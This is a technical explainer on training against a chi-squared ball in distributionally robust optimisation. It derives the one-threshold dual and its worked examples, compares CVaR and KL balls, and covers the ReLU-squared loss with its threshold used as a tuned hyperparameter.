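# Training against a chi-squared ball of distributions: the dual problem, its threshold and how both are tuned

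## What a chi-squared ball is and what training against it means

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way to train a model, or make any other decision from data, when future data may follow a different distribution. DRO minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, whereas ordinary training minimises the expected loss under just one. A common choice is the chi-squared ball, which contains every distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training data. The method comes from operations research, and in machine learning it is mainly used to correct models that do well on average but badly on a minority of their data.

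The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each training example a number, larger for a worse prediction, and ERM picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss. Each of the n examples has weight 1/n in that average, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the total weight, however badly the model predicts its examples.

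Suppose model A has loss 0.2 on 90% of the examples and 2.0 on the other 10%, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.38. Model B has loss 0.5 on every example. ERM selects A because 0.38 is less than 0.50, although the worst 10% of examples have four times the loss they would have under B. The average alone doesn't show this disparity, since a model with loss 0.38 on every example would have the same average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern representation disparity. Their main example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on minority accents.

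If the training data record which group each example belongs to, group DRO can be used to minimise the highest loss among these predefined groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) extends this method to language tasks with structured outputs. Often, however, nobody has recorded the groups, or nobody knows in advance which ones matter. The chi-squared ball needs no group labels because it limits only how far the weights on individual examples may stray from equality.

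### Weights, divergence and the ball

Write P for the training distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each example, and Q for some alternative. The likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP is the factor by which Q multiplies the weight of each example. It is never negative, and its average under P is 1, since the new weights must still add up to one. The expected loss under Q is then a weighted average over the original data:

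E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[L ℓ]

Suppose Q raises the badly served tenth to 40% of the total. Members of that tenth get L = 4, and everyone else gets L = 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Under this Q, model A's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.92.

The chi-squared divergence measures how uneven the factors are:

D(Q,P) = ½ E_P[(L − 1)²]

Because L has mean 1, this is half the variance of L. For the Q just described, it equals ½ (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.5. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D(Q,P) ≤ ρ, or equivalently E_P[L²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only P.

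The robust risk of a model is its largest expected loss over the ball, and DRO looks for the parameters that make this number smallest:

minimise over θ: max { E_P[L ℓ(θ)] : L ≥ 0, E_P[L] = 1, E_P[L²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ }

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the inner maximum as an adversarial reweighting chosen after the losses are known. The worst weights therefore depend on θ, and they shift during training as some examples become easier and others harder. DRO differs in this way from the older practice of giving rare examples a fixed extra weight.

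For moderate radii the robust risk has a closed form, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, obtain in a few lines. Since L − 1 averages to zero, the rise in expected loss from P to Q equals E_P[(L − 1)(ℓ − m)], where m is the mean loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the standard deviation of L times the standard deviation of ℓ. The first of these is at most √(2ρ), so

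robust risk ≤ m + √(2ρ · Var_P(ℓ))

Equality holds when L − 1 is proportional to ℓ − m, that is, when each example gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss lies above or below the mean. This is possible as long as no weight has to go below zero. (Duchi and Namkoong write the radius as ρ/n, so an extra n appears under their square root.)

Model A's losses have a standard deviation of 0.54, which gives the following values.

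| Radius ρ | L on the 90% | L on the 10% | Share of the 10% under the worst Q | Robust risk of A | Robust risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 25% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 40% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7 | 70% | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Model B has the same loss on every example, so reweighting cannot raise its risk. DRO switches from selecting A to selecting B at a radius of about 0.025. At ρ = 4.5 the easy examples have zero weight, so a larger ball cannot raise A's robust risk above 2.0, its highest loss, although the square-root formula would keep increasing. When the losses take more distinct values, the examples with the lowest losses reach zero weight first, while the weights of the rest continue to adjust. This is why the dual problem contains a threshold on the loss.

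The formula also makes the robust risk look like an average plus a penalty on spread. The drawback of training on that sum directly, according to Duchi and Namkoong, is that the penalty is in general not convex in θ, even when the loss is, so a solver can get stuck in a poor local minimum. The robust risk is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses.

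The robust risk depends only on the losses, regardless of which group they fall on. If model A's hard examples, a tenth of the data, were spread evenly over two groups, both groups would have an average loss of 0.38, yet the robust risk at ρ = 0.5 would still be 0.92. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's average loss cannot exceed the robust risk if the ball is large enough to contain the group's distribution. The size required depends on the group's share of the data. This upper bound is close when losses differ mainly between groups. It is loose when the hard examples are the high-loss tail of a group that does well on average, and training then focuses on those examples instead of on the group that is worse off. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore advise against using the method for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, where the minority with high losses may not be the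 demographic group that has faced discrimination.

### Why the worst case contains no new examples

A chi-squared ball contains only reweightings of the data. Suppose Q adds probability mass ε to a point that has probability p under P. L then rises by ε/p at that point, and the point alone contributes ½ p (ε/p)² = ε²/(2p) to the divergence. Adding 1% of the mass contributes 0.005 if the point has probability 1%, but 50 if it has probability one in a million, and the contribution grows without limit as p falls to zero. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) therefore sets the divergence to infinity whenever Q puts mass where P has none.

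When P is the empirical distribution of the training sample, every distribution in the ball puts all its weight on the n observed examples. This kind of DRO can therefore protect a group that is rare in the data, but not a group or kind of input that is missing from it.

This depends on the direction of the divergence, which is not symmetric. The version above, with the data as the reference in the denominator, is Pearson's. Swapping P and Q gives Neyman's, and Kuhn and colleagues' analysis implies that distributions in a Neyman ball can put some mass on new points but must keep some on every observed one.

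### Two normalisations

Authors disagree about the ½ in front of the divergence, and a radius means nothing until one knows which convention it belongs to. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) leaves the ½ out, as do Kuhn and colleagues. Duchi and Namkoong keep it, and so does *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*. Both forms appear in Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*: one table lists (t − 1)² under the name "modified χ²-distance", and the next has ½(t − 1)² as a member of the Cressie–Read family, a one-parameter family of divergences. (Their plain "χ²-distance" is Neyman's.)

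If r is a radius in the convention without the ½, the same ball has radius ρ = r/2 in the convention with it.

| | With the ½ (used throughout) | Without the ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | ½ E_P[(L − 1)²] | E_P[(L − 1)²] |
| Ball | E_P[L²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ | E_P[L²] ≤ 1 + r |
| Robust risk at moderate radius | m + √(2ρ · Var_P(ℓ)) | m + √(r · Var_P(ℓ)) |
| The Q with L = 2/3 and L = 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) gives the right-hand version of the robust risk, under the same condition that no weight reaches zero.

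Hashimoto and colleagues mix the two conventions. They define the ball without the ½, but the multiplier in their training objective is √(1 + 2r), which is correct for a ball with the ½. Under their definition it should be √(1 + r). For a smallest group of 10%, their radius is r = 81, so the multiplier is about 12.8 instead of 9.1. Training with their formula therefore covers a ball with twice the stated radius. The upper bound on group loss still holds, since a larger ball can only raise the worst case, but it is looser than necessary.

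### CVaR, and two other kinds of ball

A close relative of the chi-squared ball caps each weight separately, requiring L ≤ 1/α. The largest expected loss over all Q in this set is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α. The worst Q puts as much weight as the cap allows on the highest losses, so CVaR equals the average loss of the worst α fraction of the data. For model A at α = 0.25, the worst quarter consists of the hard 10% of the data and another 15% from the easy examples, so CVaR is (0.1 × 2.0 + 0.15 × 0.2)/0.25 = 0.92, the same as the chi-squared robust risk at ρ = 0.5. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α, which makes α easier to interpret than ρ.

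The two sets of distributions differ, and the agreement at 0.92 comes from the simple pattern of losses. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) defines both: CVaR caps the largest weight, whereas the chi-squared ball limits the mean square of all the weights. In a sample of 1,000, CVaR at α = 0.25 can multiply an example's weight by at most 4, while a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 can multiply the weight of one example with an extreme loss by about 33, provided the other weights stay nearly equal.

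These limits also determine how much data robust training needs. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) bounds the shortfall of a learned decision rule. For CVaR, the sampling-error term in the bound has a factor of 1/α, which is the largest weight allowed. For chi-squared, the factor is √(1 + 2ρ), which is the largest root-mean-square weight allowed.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball limits E_P[L log L]. Because L log L grows more slowly than L², the ball allows more extreme weights, and the factor in the same bound is exp(ρ). A Wasserstein ball instead limits how far the data points have to move to turn P into Q, so it includes distributions that put weight on points nobody observed. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives this as a reason to prefer it to KL balls. Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper acknowledges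 the advantage but says that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions.

### From inventories to fairness

Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work kept to sets like Scarf's, which contain every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets include many that ample data would rule out. A ball around the observed data avoids this problem, and it shrinks to the data as its radius goes to zero.

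Diego Klabjan and co-authors used the chi-squared statistic in an inventory problem before Aharon Ben-Tal, Dick den Hertog and their co-authors gave a general treatment, in the 2011 discussion paper and then in *Management Science* in 2013. Ben-Tal and den Hertog's group built the sets as confidence regions for unknown probabilities and showed that a solver can efficiently handle the resulting linear problems for most of the usual divergences, including chi-squared. Their examples were asset pricing and a newsvendor stocking several items.

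Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, applied Ben-Tal's problem to machine learning, with model parameters in place of stock levels and a training algorithm that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Both of their 2016 papers use the ball to guard against sampling error, so its radius, ρ/n, shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows. Their 2018 paper keeps the radius fixed however much data arrives, because it guards against a change in the population or a hidden subpopulation within it, and more data from the same source does not remove that danger.

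Hashimoto and colleagues applied the fixed ball to fairness in the same year. They studied services that retrain on their own users' data. Users in a group that gets worse predictions are more likely to leave, so the next training set contains fewer examples from that group and the next model serves it even worse. Repeated ERM can therefore make an initially fair model unfair. Their method needs a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the data, but no group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies this label-free approach to large pre-trained networks for tabular data.

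## The dual: one threshold in place of a worst-case distribution

The maximum inside the robust risk runs over one weight per example, so a training set of a million examples needs a million weights. Convex duality replaces this search with a search over a single number, the threshold η:

robust risk = inf over η of { √(1 + 2ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½ + η }

Here (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so (ℓ − η)₊ is the part of the loss above the threshold η. The right-hand side is the dual problem, a minimisation over η. Training is a minimisation over θ, so a solver can minimise over θ and η together and never has to represent Q.

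### A proof from two inequalities

Fix θ, so that the losses are just a list of numbers, and choose any η. Because L has mean 1,

E_P[L ℓ] = η + E_P[L (ℓ − η)]

L is never negative, so replacing ℓ − η with its positive part can only raise the right-hand side. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_P[L (ℓ − η)₊] is at most (E_P[L²])^½ · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½, and the ball limits the first factor to √(1 + 2ρ). Every Q in the ball therefore satisfies

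E_P[L ℓ] ≤ F(η), where F(η) = √(1 + 2ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½ + η

So F(η) is an upper bound on the robust risk for every η. A badly chosen η makes the bound looser but still valid, which is why η can also be held fixed during training.

It remains to find an η at which some Q reaches the bound. The first inequality is an equality if L is zero wherever the loss is below η. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality if L is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊, which already implies the first condition. Since L must have mean 1, the worst-case weights are

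L = (ℓ − η)₊ / E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]

This L must also use up the whole radius, so that E_P[L²] = 1 + 2ρ. Substituting the weights turns that requirement into a condition on η alone:

(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊])² / E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²] = 1/(1 + 2ρ)

If η satisfies this condition, the corresponding Q lies in the ball and its expected loss equals F(η). No other Q in the ball has a higher expected loss, and no other η gives a smaller value of F, so the two sides of the dual are equal. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives the same condition. Levy and colleagues list the dual, the weights and the condition in an appendix, and their code finds η by bisection.

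As η rises from −∞ to the highest loss, the left-hand side of the condition falls from 1 to the share of examples that have the highest loss. A solution therefore exists unless 1/(1 + 2ρ) is smaller than that share. In that case the ball contains a Q that puts all its weight on the highest-loss examples, so the robust risk equals the highest loss, and F has its minimum at η equal to that loss. If a single example out of n has the highest loss, the robust risk reaches that loss at ρ = (n − 1)/2.

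The condition also limits how much of the data can have zero weight under the worst Q. The left-hand side of the condition is at most the share of examples with losses above η, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, so that share is at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). This bound is half the data at ρ = 0.5 and a tenth at ρ = 4.5.

### The threshold in the 90%/10% example

The table gives F(η) at two radii for model A, which has loss 0.2 on 90% of the examples and 2.0 on the rest.

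| η | F(η) at ρ = 0.5 | F(η) at ρ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.10 | 3.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.96 | 2.76 |
| −0.16 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At ρ = 0.5 the minimum is at η = −0.16. The losses exceed this threshold by 0.36 and 2.16, so the mean excess is 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 2.16 = 0.54 and the mean squared excess is 0.5832. The condition holds, since 0.54²/0.5832 = 1/2. The weights are 0.36/0.54 = 2/3 and 2.16/0.54 = 4, the same as those found earlier without the dual. The robust risk is √(2 × 0.5832) − 0.16 = 0.92.

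The threshold η is negative here, although no loss is. A threshold below every loss excludes no example, but it still determines how unequal the weights are, because each example's weight is proportional to its loss minus η. At η = −0.16, an example with loss 2.0 has 2.16/0.36 = 6 times the weight of one with loss 0.2. Lowering η brings this ratio closer to 1, and as η → −∞ every weight approaches 1, as in ERM. A solver that restricts η to non-negative values because losses are non-negative would miss the minimum at this radius, though the error here would be only about 0.01.

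At ρ = 4.5, the threshold reaches 0.2, the loss of the easy examples, so they have zero weight and the robust risk is 2.0. Every η from 0.2 to 2.0 is optimal at exactly this radius, because only the hard tenth lies above the threshold and F(η) = √10 · √0.1 · (2 − η) + η = 2. For any larger radius, the only minimum is at η = 2.0.

### Small radii: the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

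When η is below every loss, the positive part has no effect. With m for the mean loss and σ for its standard deviation, the mean squared excess is then σ² + (m − η)², so

F(η) = √(1 + 2ρ) · √(σ² + (m − η)²) + η

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + 2ρ)(m − η)² = σ² + (m − η)², and therefore

η = m − σ/√(2ρ)

Substituting this back gives the earlier closed form for the robust risk, m + √(2ρ)·σ. For model A, with m = 0.38 and σ = 0.54, the threshold is −0.70 at ρ = 0.125, −0.16 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.11 at ρ = 2.

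The derivation is valid only if this η is no higher than the lowest loss. Equivalently, the weights it implies,

L = 1 + √(2ρ) · (ℓ − m)/σ,

must not be negative for any example. Duchi and Namkoong, in their 2016 paper, state this as the exact condition for the formula to hold. In terms of the radius, it requires 2ρ ≤ σ²/(m − ℓ_min)², where ℓ_min is the lowest loss. For model A the limit is (0.54/0.18)² = 9, so the formula is exact up to ρ = 4.5.

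With only two loss values, the formula stops being exact at the same radius where the robust risk reaches the highest loss. With three values, there can be a gap between those two radii. Suppose model C has loss 0 on half the examples, 1 on 40% and 3 on the remaining 10%. Its mean loss is 0.7 and its standard deviation is 0.9, so the formula is exact up to a radius of about 0.83. Now take ρ = 1.5.

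| | Weight at loss 0 | Weight at loss 1 | Weight at loss 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, m + √(2ρ)·σ | −0.35 | 1.58 | 5.43 | 2.26 |
| Dual, η = 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.20 |

The dual's weights have mean 1 and mean square 4 = 1 + 2ρ, as required. The formula's weights also satisfy both equations, but they include a negative weight, which a probability distribution cannot have. In general, m + √(2ρ)·σ is the largest value of E_P[L ℓ] when L may be negative. Dropping the requirement L ≥ 0 enlarges the set of candidates, so the formula can overstate the robust risk but never understate it. Duchi and Namkoong also show that the overstatement is at most 2ρ times the range of the losses. For losses between 0 and 1 and ρ = 0.01, this bound is 0.02.

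Because of the negative weight, gradient descent on m + √(2ρ)·σ would raise model C's loss on the half of the examples it already predicts perfectly, since that reduces the spread. Gradient descent on the robust risk gives those examples zero weight.

Negative weights also explain why the formula can fail to be convex when the loss is convex. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex if all the weights are non-negative, but a single negative weight can make it non-convex. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of the loss |θ − X|, where X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of this loss has two minima, at θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25, and is constant for |θ| ≥ 2. At ρ = 2, the formula gives a lower value at θ = 0.25 (2.66) than at the centre, θ = 0 (2.70). The robust risk has its minimum at the centre, where it is 2.00, compared with 2.25 at θ = 0.25.

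Duchi and Namkoong wanted a convex substitute for the formula. Standard bounds on a model's expected loss on new data add a term proportional to √(Var(ℓ)/n) to its average training loss, which suggests minimising that sum instead of the average alone. Maurer and Pontil proposed this in 2009 but had no general way to solve the problem, which is non-convex. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that even simple problems with a mean-variance objective are NP-hard when the loss is convex, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. With a radius of ρ/n, the robust risk supplies the same penalty in convex form, up to a difference that shrinks as 1/n, while the penalty shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. If the losses are bounded and their variance is not zero, the probability that this difference is exactly zero approaches one as the sample grows.

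Kuhn and colleagues show that, for bounded losses, training against balls based on a broad class of other divergences also amounts to variance regularisation, to leading order in the radius. The choice of divergence therefore matters little when the ball is very small, but it does matter at the fixed, larger radii that protect minorities, where the worst Q may give some examples no weight at all.

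### The general route: two multipliers

The Cauchy–Schwarz proof is short but specific to chi-squared. A more general method applies to any divergence of the form E_P[f(L)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For chi-squared, f(t) = ½(t − 1)². Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, gives each constraint a multiplier: λ ≥ 0 for the limit on the divergence, and a second number, here called κ, for the requirement that L has mean 1. The Lagrangian, which moves both constraints into the objective, is

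E_P[L ℓ − λ f(L) − κ L] + λρ + κ

For any λ and κ, the maximum of this expression over all L ≥ 0 is an upper bound on the robust risk. The lowest such bound equals the robust risk because the problem is convex and, for every ρ > 0, the divergence at L = 1 is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The constraints were the only connection between the weights of different examples. Once they are in the objective, each example's weight has its own one-dimensional problem: maximise L(ℓ − κ) − λ f(L) over L ≥ 0. The maximum is λ f*((ℓ − κ)/λ), where f*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. Hence

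robust risk = inf over λ ≥ 0 and κ of { E_P[λ f*((ℓ − κ)/λ)] + λρ + κ }

Duchi and Namkoong start from this result in their 2018 paper and then eliminate λ. In the chi-squared case, st − ½(t − 1)² is largest at t = 1 + s, or at t = 0 if s is below −1. The conjugate is therefore f*(s) = ½(s + 1)₊² − ½. The positive part comes from the requirement that weights cannot be negative. Substituting f* and writing η = κ − λ gives

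inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(2λ) + λ(1 + 2ρ)/2 + η }

The first term falls as λ rises and the second grows. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

λ = (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(1 + 2ρ))^½

At this λ the two terms add up to √(1 + 2ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½, and the result is the one-threshold dual.

The longer route also shows what the multipliers mean. At the optimum, λ equals E_P[(ℓ − η)₊], so the worst-case weights are L = (ℓ − η)₊/λ. An example's weight reaches zero when its loss falls to η, and an example with loss κ = η + λ keeps its original weight. For model A at ρ = 0.5, λ is 0.54 and κ is 0.38, which is the mean loss. λ is also the rate at which the robust risk grows with the radius, so increasing ρ by 0.01 near ρ = 0.5 raises model A's robust risk by about 0.0054.

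Duchi and Namkoong carry out the same elimination for every member of the Cressie–Read family with index k > 1; chi-squared is k = 2. The dual keeps its shape, but the power to which it raises the excess loss becomes k/(k − 1):

inf over η of { (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k/(k−1))])^((k−1)/k) + η }

For k = 1.5 the excess is cubed, so high losses count for more. As k grows, the power approaches 1, which is its value in the dual of CVaR:

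CVaR at level α = inf over η of { E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α + η }

The optimal η for CVaR is the quantile that separates the worst fraction α of the losses from the rest, and every example above it has the same weight, 1/α. With chi-squared, the weight rises in proportion to how far the loss exceeds η. Duchi and Namkoong note that Krokhmal had already proposed duals of this kind in the financial risk literature, as higher-order versions of CVaR.

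The power also determines how heavy a tail the losses may have. A chi-squared robust risk is finite if the squared loss has a finite expectation, whereas a KL ball requires an exponential of the loss to have one. For KL, Shapiro eliminates the other multiplier, which leaves

inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

This dual has no threshold. The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), so however easy an example is, its weight never reaches zero.

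### A price on divergence instead of a limit

A common variant has no fixed radius and charges a price λ for each unit of divergence. The penalised risk is the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] − λ D(Q,P) over all Q, and its dual is

inf over η of { E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(2λ) + η + λ/2 }

The optimal η solves E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] = λ, and the worst-case weights are again (ℓ − η)₊/λ. Adding λρ to this expression gives exactly the two-variable dual of the previous derivation, so

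robust risk at radius ρ = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { penalised risk at price λ + λρ }

For model A at λ = 0.54, the penalised risk is 0.65, and adding 0.54 × 0.5 gives the robust risk of 0.92. A trained model θ that minimises the robust risk at radius ρ also minimises the penalised risk at its optimal λ, because θ and that λ together minimise the sum on the right.

A fixed penalty λ and a fixed radius nevertheless behave differently while θ is changing. If no weight is zero, the worst-case Q under penalty λ has divergence Var(ℓ)/(2λ²), which is 0.5 for model A at λ = 0.54. If training halved all of model A's losses, the divergence would fall to 0.125, so a fixed penalty moves the objective closer to ERM as the losses become more equal. With a fixed radius, the weights would stay at 2/3 and 4.

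λ is also in the same units as the loss, whereas ρ has no units. Multiplying all of model A's losses by ten leaves the weights at ρ = 0.5 unchanged, but at λ = 0.54 it shifts all the weight onto the hard tenth. A value of λ that works for one loss function therefore can't simply be reused for another. Levy and colleagues still think tuning λ directly on validation data is sensible in many cases, because practitioners rarely know the right ρ in advance.

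Levy and colleagues show that the penalised risk equals m + Var(ℓ)/(2λ) when λ is at least m − ℓ_min. A large λ therefore penalises the variance of the loss. A small radius ρ penalises its standard deviation, because minimising Var(ℓ)/(2λ) + λρ over λ gives √(2ρ · Var(ℓ)).

### Convexity, and what neural networks lose

If the loss is convex in θ for every example, as it is for linear and logistic regression, then F is jointly convex in θ and η. Each ℓ(θ) − η is convex in the pair because subtracting η only adds a linear term, and taking the positive part preserves convexity. The root mean square of these excesses is a norm, so it is convex, and it never decreases when one of the non-negative excesses grows. Applying it to convex functions therefore gives another convex function, and adding the linear term η keeps it convex. Convexity has to be checked for the root mean square as a whole,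 because the square root by itself is concave.

Shapiro's proof shows that the dual is jointly convex in θ, κ and λ for any divergence. Each example contributes L(ℓ(θ) − κ) − λ f(L) before the maximisation over its weight L. This is jointly convex for a fixed L ≥ 0, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Both the dual and the robust risk are convex because the weights are never negative.

Joint convexity means that any local minimum over θ and η is global. It also means that if a solver finds the best θ for each η, the resulting minimum is a convex function of η. Hashimoto and colleagues use this to justify a binary search over the threshold.

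A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so neither guarantee holds. Gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum, as it may in ERM, and the best attainable value may have several local minima as η varies, so a binary search can end at the wrong one. The dual is still exact, and F is still convex in η at any fixed θ, because both results treat θ as fixed and depend only on the list of losses. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* describes a similar problem, in which the search for a treatment rule may be non-convex but the search for the worst-case distribution remains convex.

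The rewriting adds no false solutions either. The gradient of F with respect to θ, taken at the optimal threshold, is

E_P[L ∇ℓ(θ)], with L = (ℓ − η)₊ / E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]

This is the ordinary gradient with each example multiplied by its worst-case weight, and it is also the gradient of the robust risk wherever the worst-case weights are unique. If training reaches a point where the derivatives of F with respect to θ and η are both zero, the threshold η is optimal for the current θ because F is convex in η. F then equals the robust risk, and the point is also a stationary point of the original problem.

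## The ReLU-squared loss and the threshold as a hyperparameter

The dual turns robust training into a minimisation over the model parameters θ and one threshold η. Hashimoto and colleagues simplify the problem further by holding η fixed while they train θ. The dual value

F(θ, η) = √(1 + 2ρ) · (E_P[(ℓ(θ) − η)₊²])^½ + η

then depends on θ only through the expectation inside the root. Taking a square root, multiplying by a positive constant and adding η all leave the order of the values unchanged, so the θ that minimises F also minimises

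E_P[(ℓ(θ) − η)₊²]

The ReLU-squared loss subtracts η from the usual loss, applies the ReLU and squares the result, as Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) describe in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(x, 0), a standard component of neural networks. An existing training program needs only this change to each example's loss before averaging. The radius ρ does not appear in the loss.

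### Why the square root has to go

The gradient of the ReLU-squared loss is

E_P[2(ℓ − η)₊ ∇ℓ]

Each example whose loss exceeds the threshold contributes its ordinary gradient times twice the excess, and the other examples contribute nothing. Most training programs estimate gradients from minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. The full gradient is a plain average of the examples' contributions, so the average over a minibatch equals it in expectation, whatever the batch size. Stochastic gradient descent can therefore minimize this loss just as it minimizes the average loss.

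The gradient of the square-root form is, apart from the constant √(1 + 2ρ),

E_P[(ℓ − η)₊ ∇ℓ] / (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½

A minibatch estimate replaces both expectations with averages over the same few examples. It is generally biased, because the expected value of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the expected values. With a batch of one, the excess in the numerator cancels the excess in the denominator and leaves only ∇ℓ, so every example above the threshold gets the same weight, however large its loss.

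Model A from the earlier example has loss 0.2 on 90% of the data and 2.0 on the other 10%. With the threshold at η = 0.1, the excesses are 0.1 and 1.9. The table shows the share of the total expected weight that falls on the high-loss 10%.

| Batch size | ReLU-squared loss | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 10% |
| 10 | 68% | 37% |
| All the data | 68% | 68% |

About 35% of random batches of ten contain no hard example. In such a batch, the square-root form divides the easy examples' excess by itself and gives them full weight, whereas the ReLU-squared loss gives them a small gradient. The ReLU-squared gradient is still noisy, because one hard example has 19 times the weight of an easy one. This noise averages out over many steps, but only a larger batch reduces the error of the square-root form.

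### Every threshold gives an upper bound

Hashimoto and colleagues justify fixing η with a chain of two inequalities:

worst-group risk ≤ robust risk ≤ F(θ, η)

The first holds if the ball is large enough for the smallest group, whose share of the data is at least α_min. The second, from the proof of the dual, holds for every η. So whatever threshold a model is trained with, its dual value after training is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least α_min of the data, including groups that nobody has identified. The user can therefore treat η as a hyperparameter, chosen outside the training run like a learning rate.

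Hashimoto and colleagues search over η to find the threshold that gives the tightest bound. For each candidate η, they train a model on the ReLU-squared loss and then compute its full dual value, restoring the square root, the multiplier and the added η. They choose the pair of η and model with the lowest dual value. If every run finds its true minimum, this model also has the lowest robust risk, because minimising over θ for each η and then over η is the same as minimising over both at once.

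Suppose the only models available are A and B, where B has loss 0.5 on every example, and take ρ = 0.5.

| η | Model with the lower ReLU-squared loss | Its ReLU-squared loss | Its dual value F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | A | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| −0.5 | B | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0 | B | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | B | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | B | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | A and B tie | 0 | 2.00 |

The lowest dual value is 0.50, which is the robust risk of model B. The search finds the right model and an exact bound on its risk.

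The third column shows why a training program cannot learn η by minimising the ReLU-squared loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to η is −2E_P[(ℓ − η)₊], which is never positive, so gradient descent would keep raising η until it passed the highest loss, where the ReLU-squared loss is zero for any model. In the full dual value, the added η counteracts this by penalising a higher threshold. The root, the multiplier and the added η don't affect which θ is best for a given η, but all three affect which η is best.

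When each example's loss is convex in θ, a binary search can replace a grid, and each trained model indicates which way to move. The slope of F with respect to η is

1 − √(1 + 2ρ) · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] / (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])^½

Since θ is optimal for the current η, this is also the slope of the lowest attainable value. If it is negative, the threshold is too low. Each training run halves the interval, so seven runs reduce an interval of width 4 to about 0.03. With neural networks, a binary search can end at the wrong minimum, so a grid of thresholds is safer, but it requires one full training run per value.

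Training at a fixed η does not require a radius ρ, but choosing η by comparing dual values does, because ρ sets the multiplier on the excess-loss term. A larger ρ gives excess losses more weight relative to η and so favours a higher threshold. Someone without a preferred value of ρ or α_min has to select η by another criterion, such as accuracy on held-out data.

The chain of inequalities holds for any distribution P, so it also applies to a held-out sample. This matters for networks that fit their training data closely, because the dual value can be low on the training set while losses on new examples are high.

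### From ERM to no gradient at all

At one extreme, a very negative η brings training close to ERM. When every loss is above the threshold and η is negative, dividing the ReLU-squared loss by 2|η| gives

E_P[ℓ] + E_P[ℓ²]/(2|η|) + |η|/2

The last term doesn't depend on θ, and the middle term goes to zero as η falls. At η = −10, one of model A's hard examples has only 1.18 times the weight of an easy one. Minimising the ReLU-squared loss selects A over B, as ERM does, at every threshold below about −0.78.

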